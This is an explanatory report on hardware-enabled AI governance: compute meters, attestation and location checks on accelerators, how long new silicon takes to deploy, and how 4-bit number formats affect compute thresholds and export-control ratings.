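# Keeping On-Chip AI Governance Mechanisms Valid as Workloads and Accelerators Change

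## What are on-chip governance mechanisms, and when does one stop being valid?

On-chip governance mechanisms are features of AI chips, or of the code that runs on them, that let an outside party such as a regulator or a treaty partner check or limit what the chips do. These chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms." Other writers use "hardware-enabled mechanisms" to mean much the same thing.

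AI chips attract this attention because they are physical objects that sit in one place, draw power and come from a few factories, while datasets and algorithms can be copied and passed on. Rules aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips could also leave most other computing unaffected, since these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

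Most proposals build on two things that accelerators already have, firmware and a root of trust. Firmware is low-level code that runs on the chip itself, and the manufacturer can usually replace it with a signed update. A root of trust is a small part of the device, with its own secret key, on which all the device's other security claims depend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has keys built into its silicon at manufacture and checks the signature on its firmware as it starts up. Similar features are common elsewhere. CNAS cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

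O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, set out four uses for such features. Chips could produce verifiable reports about training (which changes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned) and inference (which runs the model without changing them). They could also show how many accelerators a cluster links together, confirm where those accelerators are, or run only with a current licence. Some of this may need only new firmware or drivers, not new silicon. These schemes rely heavily on compute meters, attestation and location checks.

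### Meters, attestation and location checks

A compute meter counts or estimates the operations a chip has performed, usually in floating-point operations (FLOPs). In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip creates a pair of cryptographic keys and shares the public one before measuring starts. It then signs each reading with the private key, so a regulator can confirm that the reading came from that chip.

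The most obvious use for a meter is to enforce a domestic compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the US, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model. Regulators have to trust that figure because, as Ansari points out, none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical means of checking it. With meters, the regulator could add up the signed readings from every accelerator in the run and compare the total with the declared figure.

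A reading is only as reliable as the code that produced it, and attestation is a way to check that code. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it has loaded. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out the standard roles. An attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result. A working example is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA offers to owners of its data-centre GPUs. A software agent on the server requests measurements of the GPU's state, which the GPU signs with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA's root of trust. The agent sends the signed measurements to an NVIDIA service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The reference values are a list of correct measurements that NVIDIA generates with each build of the GPU's firmware. The check runs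 daily or on demand.

International agreements would rely heavily on attestation. Two states that agree to limit AI training would each want to know that the other's chips run the agreed firmware, not an altered copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for such agreements. Four include on-chip verification mechanisms, five include reporting of compute use, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

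A ping-based location check puts an upper limit on a chip's distance from a server at a known location by timing the chip's signed reply to a challenge. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending the challenge, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal travels both ways. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Using several servers narrows the area further. The check supports US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China, so a seller or an official wants to know whether chips that went to Singapore are still there. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that pings are one of the options in the Chip Security Act,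 a bill before the US Congress.

### How mature the features are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rates each on a four-step scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them.

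| Feature | Ansari's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute meter on the chip | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |
| Location check by signal timing, in software | Near-term | Can use security features already on the H100 |
| Location check built into hardware | Requires R&D | Needs strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term | Cloud companies already use it for security |
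| Attestation fit for a treaty | Requires R&D | Must withstand a state that has the chip in its hands |

The feature that treaties would need most is therefore among the least developed, which Ansari calls a structural mismatch. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the published literature. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and acknowledges that unpublished work inside chip companies may be further along.

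Metering deserves its low rating, even though some of the parts exist. The H100 has performance counters that track operations, memory accesses and traffic on the chip's links. Engineers added them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter when the chip's owner is hostile. James Petrie has instead proposed spreading about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would use fewer than 40,000 transistors and hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but a design like this would take years to develop and more years to spread.

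Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more general device, the flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It pairs an updatable checking processor with a tamper-protected enclosure around the accelerator. The device could support claims about training, such as that a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOP to train, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

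Software location checks have advanced since April. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out accelerators) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it judges location from server telemetry and communication delays. "Near-term" now looks too cautious for customers who cooperate. The rollout is weaker evidence about customers who don't, because the service's software agent runs on their own servers.

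Attestation has advanced too. Ansari, citing a 2025 source, wrote that the secure mode of current GPUs did not yet support jobs that run across several GPUs. Intel now lists multi-GPU attestation for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 in its verification service. It is unclear whether this extends to a frontier training run, which can use more than 100,000 accelerators.

### Where the logic sits

How long any of these features stays valid depends largely on where its logic is implemented. There are four possible places, and some can be changed much faster than others.

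Fixed circuitry is the slowest to change. It includes the fused keys, the counters and the hardware that computes signatures, and it changes only when a new chip replaces the old one. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that if experts retire a cryptographic method built into hardware, the owner has to replace the device.

Firmware can change on chips already in use, but normally only with the manufacturer's signature. Host software sits above firmware and consists of the drivers and agents on the server that houses the accelerator. Fleet Intelligence's agent is an example. It installs through ordinary Linux package managers, so a data centre can update it during normal maintenance.

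The verifier's rules and reference values are the fastest to change, because nobody has to touch the chip or the server. They include the list of correct firmware measurements, the positions of the servers that send pings, and the threshold that defines a violation. A company can edit its list the same day, but a legislature takes longer. The EU AI Act, for example, allows updates to its compute threshold but contains no formula for making them automatically.

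The layers that are easy to update are often also easier for the wrong person to alter. Host software, for example, runs on a machine that belongs to the party under inspection. O'Gara and colleagues raise this problem for cluster management tools. These tools already hold detailed information about which chips connect to which, and they may be the simplest solution when the operator is friendly, but it is unclear whether they could enforce a restriction securely. Putting more of a mechanism into silicon makes it harder to tamper with, but also harder to correct when the chips or their workloads change.

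### Three conditions of validity

An on-chip governance mechanism is valid as long as its readings can be trusted, it covers the hardware doing the work, and what it measures still corresponds to what the rule is meant to regulate. Changes in chips and workloads can break each of these conditions separately, and each failure has to be fixed in a different place.

A meter's readings can become wrong without any tampering. O'Gara and colleagues mention clock cycles as one thing a meter might count. Such a meter might multiply cycles by 1,000 operations per cycle, which is right for the chip it was designed for. If the next generation performs 2,000 per cycle and nobody corrects the factor, every reading will be half the true figure, though its signature will still be genuine. New firmware or a new entry in the verifier's tables would fix this. A meter wired to one kind of arithmetic unit is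 harder to fix if the next chip adds another kind, because the counter never receives the new unit's operations.

A governance mechanism can fail to cover some chips even if every reading it takes is sound. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of NVIDIA accelerators, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only for the two newer ones, so an operator with a mixed fleet gets integrity checks on only part of it. The gap probably lies in what NVIDIA's service supports rather than in the silicon, since Intel's service attests the H100, which is a Hopper chip. If so, a software update could close it. But an update can't add a root of trust to accelerators built without one.

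A workload can also spread beyond the hardware a mechanism covers. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers have a strong interest in training one model across several smaller clusters in different places, in which case a complete reading from one site describes only a fraction of the run. They expect decentralised training to weaken workload attestation and limits on cluster size the most, and to affect location checks less.

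An on-chip mechanism also provides no information about chips outside the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten treat monitoring known chips and searching for hidden ones as separate problems, and they expect the search to fail first as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It had identified the buildings for only 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites.

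The link to the rule is the hardest condition to keep, because it can break even when every chip reports accurately. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold uses training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. A developer can now make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. That work is inference, so it adds nothing to the training total, and even a perfect meter's reading becomes a weaker indicator of capability. Training compute for frontier systems has also doubled roughly every six months, according to figures that Ansari cites, which pushes more models over the threshold. One group of researchers has already recommended raising it to 10²⁶. New firmware could help a meter count inference too, but a legislator or regulator would still have to decide how much of it matters.

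Location checks have a similar problem. Export controls are meant to limit who can use advanced accelerators, and a chip's location is good evidence of who is using it only while the user is near the chip. A customer in a restricted country can rent time on an accelerator in a permitted country, and the location check will correctly show that the chip has not moved. The US Department of Commerce has issued separate rules on remote access.

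## How fast do AI chips and workloads change, and how long does new silicon take?

A governance feature that needs new circuitry would take roughly four to eight years to reach most of the computing power that matters, according to two published estimates. NVIDIA now releases a new generation of accelerators about every two years. By the time a feature designed for 2026 chips became widespread, it would have to work on chips two to four generations newer.

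### From a design to a deployed fleet

A new hardware feature goes through several stages before it matters to a regulator. The chip maker has to design it, integrate it into the chip and test the result. A factory then makes the chips, and other companies assemble them into servers and racks. Finally, customers have to buy enough of them that older chips without the feature become a small share of the total.

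Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that adding a feature to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They expect the previous generation to remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one launches. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make their chips secure enough. Ansari reports that the CNAS team allowed four more years for wide deployment.

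| Stage | Petrie and Aarne | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1 to 4 years | 1.5 to 4 years |
| Spread through the fleet | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 4 years |
| Total | 3.7 to 7.9 years | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Finished, if work began in December 2026 | 2030 to 2034 | 2032 to 2034 |

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because Onni Aarne worked on both. The development figures are also uncertain. NVIDIA doesn't publish its design timelines, and Petrie and Aarne call their range a rough estimate. They rely on reports that a major change to a chip's architecture takes about three years from design to rollout. The work also needs a lot of help from each manufacturer, which may not want to share its designs.

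There is better evidence for how long a feature takes to spread. Epoch AI estimated each generation's share of the total computing power of NVIDIA chips through the end of 2024, and found that older generations tend to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. Ampere's share fell from 86% in early 2023, when its successor, Hopper, first appears in the data, to 21% at the end of 2024.

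Both totals start when a manufacturer begins serious work, which may not have happened yet for some features. Nearly three years after the CNAS estimate, compute meters have no functional prototype. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies plan to build many large data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may keep using that hardware afterwards. A three-year design process that began in April 2025, when they wrote, would miss that date. This is one reason they also consider firmware changes and parts that can be added to existing accelerators, which would be quicker to deploy but generally less secure.

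### How often new accelerators arrive

The gap between NVIDIA's generations has shrunk from more than three years to less than two. In Epoch AI's data, Volta chips first appear at the start of 2017, Ampere in spring 2020, Hopper at the start of 2023 and Blackwell around the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had recorded no sales of the next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin systems, which combine Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's Vera processors, brought in $20 billion the next quarter. That is about 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue NVIDIA announced for that quarter.

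NVIDIA (2026) describes its pace as an "annual cadence," which is accurate only if one counts upgrades within a generation, such as the Blackwell Ultra chips it sold in 2025. These upgrades matter for governance mechanisms because even a modest revision can change what a meter has to measure or which firmware a verifier has to recognise.

Several other makers keep a similar pace. Google announced its TPU v6e in May 2024 and the next TPU, Ironwood, in April 2025. Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. Microsoft took longer, just over two years, to go from Maia 100 in November 2023 to Maia 200 in January 2026. Huawei, China's best-known maker of accelerators, published a roadmap in September 2025 with new Ascend chips every year until 2028. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was designing its own accelerator with Broadcom and planned to start deploying it in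 the second half of 2026.

The number of separate designs may be a bigger obstacle than the pace of change. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. A feature that only NVIDIA adopted could miss more than a third of the total. Google's share may well be growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power rose faster, doubling to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips are more powerful.

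Huawei is a different kind of gap, since the US and its allies can't require a Chinese company to build in their features.

### Chips made only for inference

Until recently, developers mostly used the same accelerators for training and inference. NVIDIA now also sells a separate inference product, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 processors that helps generate answers faster. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that the rack was in full production. It works alongside Rubin GPUs, which process the long input before both kinds of chip share the calculations for each piece of the answer. A meter on the GPUs alone would therefore miss part of the work.

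NVIDIA changed its plans for this product within six months, too quickly for anyone to have designed a governance feature, such as a meter, for the original chip. In September 2025 it announced an inference chip called Rubin CPX to handle the input stage. At its conference in March 2026 it presented the LPX instead. StorageReview attributes the change to NVIDIA's acquisition of Groq, a company that made inference chips. NVIDIA appears to have dropped the CPX, according to 3DTested, but has not confirmed this.

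Other companies have also begun to specialise, though they don't all divide the work the same way. Microsoft built Maia 200 for inference. Huawei's roadmap split its Ascend 950 into two versions, one mainly for processing input during inference and the other for generating output and for training. A regulator therefore can't assume that a chip sold for inference is unable to train, or that every maker's "inference chip" does the same job.

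Workloads can change without any change in the chips, and these changes can make a simple count of operations less informative. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown only 2.6-fold. New number formats, however, took three to four years to become widespread in past cycles, according to Epoch AI. A major chip design takes about as long.

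### How quickly old chips stop mattering

The faster the world adds new chips, the faster today's chips become a small share of total computing power. If installed computing power grows *g*-fold a year and nobody retires any chips, today's chips will make up 1/*g*ᵗ of the total after *t* years. With 2.5-fold annual growth, the total after three years is about 15.6 times today's level, so today's chips make up about 6% of it.

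The 2.5 figure is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the yearly growth factor, since 2024, in the computing power added each quarter. The installed total has grown at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold in the latest year. The result depends heavily on the growth rate used.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Today's chips after three years | Time until they fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
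| 1.5-fold | A hypothetical slowdown | 30% | 5.7 years |
| 2.3-fold | NVIDIA chips from 2019 to 2024 | 8% | 2.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | Quarterly additions since 2024 | 6% | 2.5 years |
| 4-fold | OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | 2% | 1.7 years |

Growth could slow. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, though these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Slower growth would keep older chips relevant for longer and raise Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

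The calculation is also too optimistic about any feature that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the feature takes three years to reach all new chips. Customers keep buying chips without it in the meantime, and by the end of those three years such chips have 15.6 times the computing power of all the AI chips in the world today. After another three years, they still have that much computing power, but their share of the total has fallen to 6%. The full six years is within both published ranges.

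A small share is good enough for rules on frontier training, because a developer that used only old chips to avoid a meter would soon fall behind. Frontier developers need far more computing power each year and can get it only by buying new chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so the chips it had in 2023 would have supplied only 6% of its computing power two years later. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

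For other rules, a chip generation's share of computing power matters much less than its absolute amount. Ampere's share of NVIDIA computing power fell from 82% in mid-2023 to 21% at the end of 2024, but in Epoch AI's data its computing power fell by only about 7%, from 8.8 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Nearly all the decline in its share came from the arrival of Hopper chips.

The Ampere chips were also still powerful enough to matter under a fixed threshold. Running at 40% of peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, 1% of the Ampere chips at the end of 2024 would perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks. A regulator who wants to know about every model above that threshold therefore can't ignore chips without meters, even if they have become a small part of the world's total.

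Growth helps even less with smuggling. A Hopper chip smuggled to China in 2024 does the same work however many Rubin chips American companies buy, and a location feature that first appears in new silicon in 2029 would not cover it. Chips may also stay in use longer where buyers can't replace them with newer ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that add-on hardware may be especially important for countries that can't buy NVIDIA's latest generation.

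### Are design cycles getting shorter?

New generations arrive more often than they used to, but each one may not take less time to design. A company with three teams working in parallel can release a chip every year while spending three years on each. A new governance feature would then miss the chips already close to completion. NVIDIA does plan well ahead, and according to 3DTested it already has two more inference chips on its roadmap: the LP35, which adds a 4-bit number format and goes with an upgraded Rubin, and the LP40, for the generation after Rubin.

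NVIDIA switched from the CPX to the LPX and had the new product in full production in less than a year, largely by acquiring technology that Groq had spent years developing. The switch is therefore weak evidence that chip design has become much faster. A regulator could hope to see a security module added similarly quickly if outside engineers finished it in advance and chip makers only had to integrate it. Chip makers would still need to redo part of the work and retest the module for each accelerator.

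AI tools already help with some parts of chip design. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months, and Google has used the method on several generations of TPU. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in 2023 and found that older methods often did as well or better, though Google objected to how they ran the test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that the company's models had found ways to save space on its chip that its engineers would have needed another month to find. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and a month is a small part of a three-year cycle.

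AI has improved much since then, so these examples probably understate how much it can help chip designers now. Testing and manufacture are harder to speed up. Factories still need months to make an advanced chip, and if a fault appears only in the finished silicon, the chip may have to be made again. There can also be a long wait between production and sales. NVIDIA said in March 2026 that Rubin's chips were in full production, but it recorded no revenue from them for more than four months afterward.

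Much faster chip design would shorten only part of the wait. If AI halved Petrie and Aarne's development time to between six months and two years, their total would fall from 3.7–7.9 years to 3.2–5.9. The time not spent on development is the time customers take to buy enough new chips to outweigh the old ones, which depends more on money, electricity and factory capacity than on design speed.

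## What does a compute meter measure when number formats change?

A training run takes about the same number of operations in any number format, so a compute meter that counts operations stays correct when developers switch from 16-bit numbers to 4-bit ones. A meter that weights each operation by the width of its numbers would report about a quarter as much for the 4-bit run, and one based on running time could report half as much. Legal thresholds for training use a plain count of operations, but chips don't always produce one directly, and developers may estimate it from running time.

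### From 32 bits to 4

A number format is how a chip stores a number. Floating-point formats resemble scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, several for an exponent that sets the range, and the rest for a fraction that sets the precision. The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps the 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits. Eight-bit formats have either 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits or 5 and 2. The usual 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so apart from the sign it can hold only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

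Developers accept the lost precision because narrower numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, so the same chip can process more of them per second. To cover a wider range with the eight values, chips let a block of neighbouring numbers share a scaling factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 12. With a scaling factor of 2, the chip can store 12 exactly as 6, 3 as 1.5 and −6 as −3. It can't store 5 exactly, because 2.5 is not one of the eight values, so 5 becomes 4 or 6.

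*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) compares two formats of this kind. In MXFP4, an industry standard, each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit factor that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, each block of 16 numbers shares a more precise 8-bit factor, and the whole array shares an additional 32-bit factor. MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5 if the block factors are included, so the width of a "4-bit" number depends on whether they are counted.

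### How far 4-bit training has gone

Training in 8-bit formats was already widespread by September 2025, according to NVIDIA, which compared 4-bit training against it. The company trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), once in each format. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse on coding, but NVIDIA suspects the difference was noise.

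NVIDIA has since used 4-bit training at a much larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token, that NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. To measure how the format affected training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, NVIDIA took copies of the model at three points in training and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-thirds of the EU's threshold. Leading AI companies rarely disclose their formats, so there may be larger 4-bit runs.

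None of these runs used 4-bit numbers throughout. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept the final 15% of the network and several other kinds of layer in higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) tested whether higher-precision layers were necessary. With every layer in NVFP4, training of an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% in BF16, the model reached 1 trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 run. The ranking of different 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so small experiments are a poor guide to the mix of formats that large runs will use.

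Formats can also change during training. NVIDIA found that switching from NVFP4 to BF16 near the end of training could narrow the 12-billion-parameter model's loss gap. Any meter whose reading depends on the format therefore has to track each layer's format throughout training.

### One run on three meters

Consider a run that trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. For each token, every active parameter takes part in three matrix multiplications. One produces the model's prediction, one passes the error back through the network, and one works out how to adjust the parameter. Each requires a multiplication and an addition, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

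6 × 10¹² parameters × 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The number of bits doesn't appear in this formula, so an **operation count** is the same or nearly the same in any format. Low-precision methods add a little arithmetic. NVIDIA's method, for example, mixes neighbouring numbers before rounding them, to spread out extreme values. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, this adds about 0.4% to one of the three multiplications.

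A **bit-weighted count** multiplies each operation by the bit width of its numbers. A run of 10²⁶ operations has a count of 1.6 × 10²⁷ in a 16-bit format and 4 × 10²⁶ in a 4-bit format, although the developer has done the same work. If 15% of the operations stay in 16-bit and the rest move to 4-bit, the count is 5.8 × 10²⁶.

A **chip-hours estimate** multiplies the chips' running time by an assumed speed. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit, the run takes about 28 million chip-hours, and an estimate that assumes this speed is correct. In 4-bit the chips finish sooner. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports training speeds for an 8-billion-parameter model on one type of accelerator. Each GPU processed 18,800 tokens per second in BF16, 27,100 with NVIDIA's 4-bit software and the model's last four blocks in BF16, and 37,900 with Hu's fastest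 4-bit method. If the larger run sped up by the same factors, it would need 19 million or 14 million chip-hours, and a meter that still assumed 16-bit speed would underestimate the operations performed.

| Format of the run | Operation count | Bit-weighted count | Chip-hours estimate at 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16-bit | 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Mostly 4-bit, about 15% in 16-bit | 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
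| Almost all 4-bit, with Hu's fastest method | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |

A regulator can't correct the chip-hours estimate just by looking up the chip's 4-bit speed. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit matrices at least four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but Hu's runs were at most about twice as fast. The chip also has to calculate scaling factors, pack the numbers and move data to and from memory, which takes up much of the time saved. If the regulator assumed a fourfold speed-up for Hu's fastest method, the estimate would be 2 × 10²⁶, twice the true figure.

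The right correction also changes as software improves. Hu's fastest method was 37% faster than NVIDIA's standard 4-bit software on the same hardware. Some developers won't want the fastest option because it can make the model worse. One of Hu's methods that was nearly as fast finished with a training loss 2.1% above BF16's, compared with 0.9% for the slower recipe that kept four blocks in BF16.

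Compute estimates based on electricity use have a similar weakness. Ansari describes proposals in which inspectors would convert a data centre's energy consumption into an approximate number of FLOP. To do this, inspectors would have to assume how much energy each operation uses, and operations in narrower formats use less.

For training thresholds, which are meant to track capability, the plain count is the best of the three measures. NVIDIA's 4-bit models were almost as good as models trained with the same number of operations in wider formats. A meter that gave each 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight would record their training runs as much smaller.

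### Rating a chip instead of a run

Weighting by width makes more sense for export controls, because officials have to rate a chip without knowing which format its buyer will use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the width in bits of the numbers it multiplies. NVIDIA's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, matching the figure in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

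BIS introduced TPP in October 2023 to replace an earlier measure, "bits x TOPS," after companies complained that there were several ways to calculate it. The main threshold was 4,800, with lower ones for chips with high performance relative to their area. BIS still uses TPP. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets several other conditions.

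Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that higher bandwidth makes it possible to train larger models. The effect of this bandwidth limit also depends on the number format. At 4,800 gigabytes per second, the H200 can move 2.4 trillion 16-bit numbers each second or, leaving aside the scaling factors, 9.6 trillion 4-bit ones.

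If halving the width always doubled the speed, a chip would have the same TPP in every format. This is almost exactly true of the H100, which has the same peak speed as the H200. Petrie and Aarne give its 8-bit speed as 1,980 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 15,840. The pattern breaks down in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and the later GB300. NVIDIA's published speeds imply the following ratings, with BF16 set to 1:

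| Width | GB200 speed | GB200 bit-weighted rating | GB300 speed | GB300 bit-weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6-bit | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Neither chip processes 6-bit numbers faster than 8-bit ones. The GB300 processes 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones, so its 4-bit rating is 1.5 times its 16-bit rating. The format used for the rating could therefore decide whether a chip is over a limit. If a chip with the same ratio had a 16-bit rating of 15,000, its 4-bit rating would be 22,500, above the 2026 limit of 21,000.

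BIS's formula calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) using whichever number format gives the highest result. It uses the bit width of the numbers being multiplied, so an operation with 4-bit inputs counts as 4-bit even if the chip adds up the results in 32-bit. These rules make TPP consistent, but a chip maker can still raise a chip's TPP by speeding up a format that some customers never use.

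US export rules also contain an older measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, which BIS still listed for general computers in 2023. It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. That was reasonable for scientific supercomputers, but the measure leaves out nearly all the work of a chip that trains AI models in 16 bits or fewer.

### When one operation becomes many

Some users need more precision than an AI chip offers at full speed. Scientific simulations often use 64-bit numbers, which software can emulate on circuits built for narrower ones, using a method like long multiplication. To multiply two 16-bit whole numbers on an 8-bit unit, software splits each number into two halves and multiplies each half of one by each half of the other. This replaces one multiplication with four, plus some additions, so a bit-weighted count doubles from 16 to 32 (4 × 8).

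The Ozaki scheme, a leading method for emulating 64-bit arithmetic, cuts each number into slices and multiplies the slices in pairs, skipping pairs too small to affect the result. With seven slices, each 64-bit multiplication takes 28 narrow ones. Emulation can still be worthwhile because the narrow units are so fast. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU's 64-bit speed as 33 trillion operations per second on dedicated circuits and up to 200 trillion with emulation.

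If a scientist emulates high-precision arithmetic on a chip's narrow-format units, a counter on those units would register about 28 operations for every one the scientist asked for. The count would be accurate, but a regulator who compared it with a threshold in ordinary FLOP would greatly overstate the work. Frontier AI training is moving towards narrower number formats, so emulation should have little effect on its totals. The risk is mainly to scientists, whose simulations could use up a chip's compute allowance far too early.

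The width of stored numbers doesn't reliably indicate the width used in calculations either. During later stages of training, the Chinese company DeepSeek rounded some of its model's weights to 4 bits, then converted them to 8 bits for the calculations, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The conversion normally loses nothing, because the 8-bit format has a wider range, and it let DeepSeek keep using its existing 8-bit training software. A bit-weighted meter that used the width of the 4-bit weights would undercount this work by half.

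### What the proposed meters depend on

The cheapest proposal is to adapt the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have. Ansari describes extra logic that would set a maximum count according to the chip's licence. However, a counter may record instructions instead of individual operations, and the number of operations per instruction depends on the number format. One common matrix instruction on NVIDIA GPUs performs 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while a 4-bit version performs 16,384. Whoever runs the meter therefore needs a table of operations per instruction and has to extend it for each new format. This is easy if the counter records the two kinds of instruction separately, but no table can recover the true number of operations from a combined count.

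In Petrie's usage-allowance design, each small security block controls some essential circuitry and stops it when the allowance runs out. A new licence renews the allowance, and the block checks the licence's signature with a public key built permanently into the silicon. The number format doesn't affect the signature check, but it may affect how much computation an allowance permits, depending on what the allowance measures. If one unit covers a fixed number of clock cycles, for example, the same allowance permits about four times as many operations in 4-bit as in 16-bit on a GB200. The regulator could issue smaller allowances, but would have to guess how much of the work will be done in each format.

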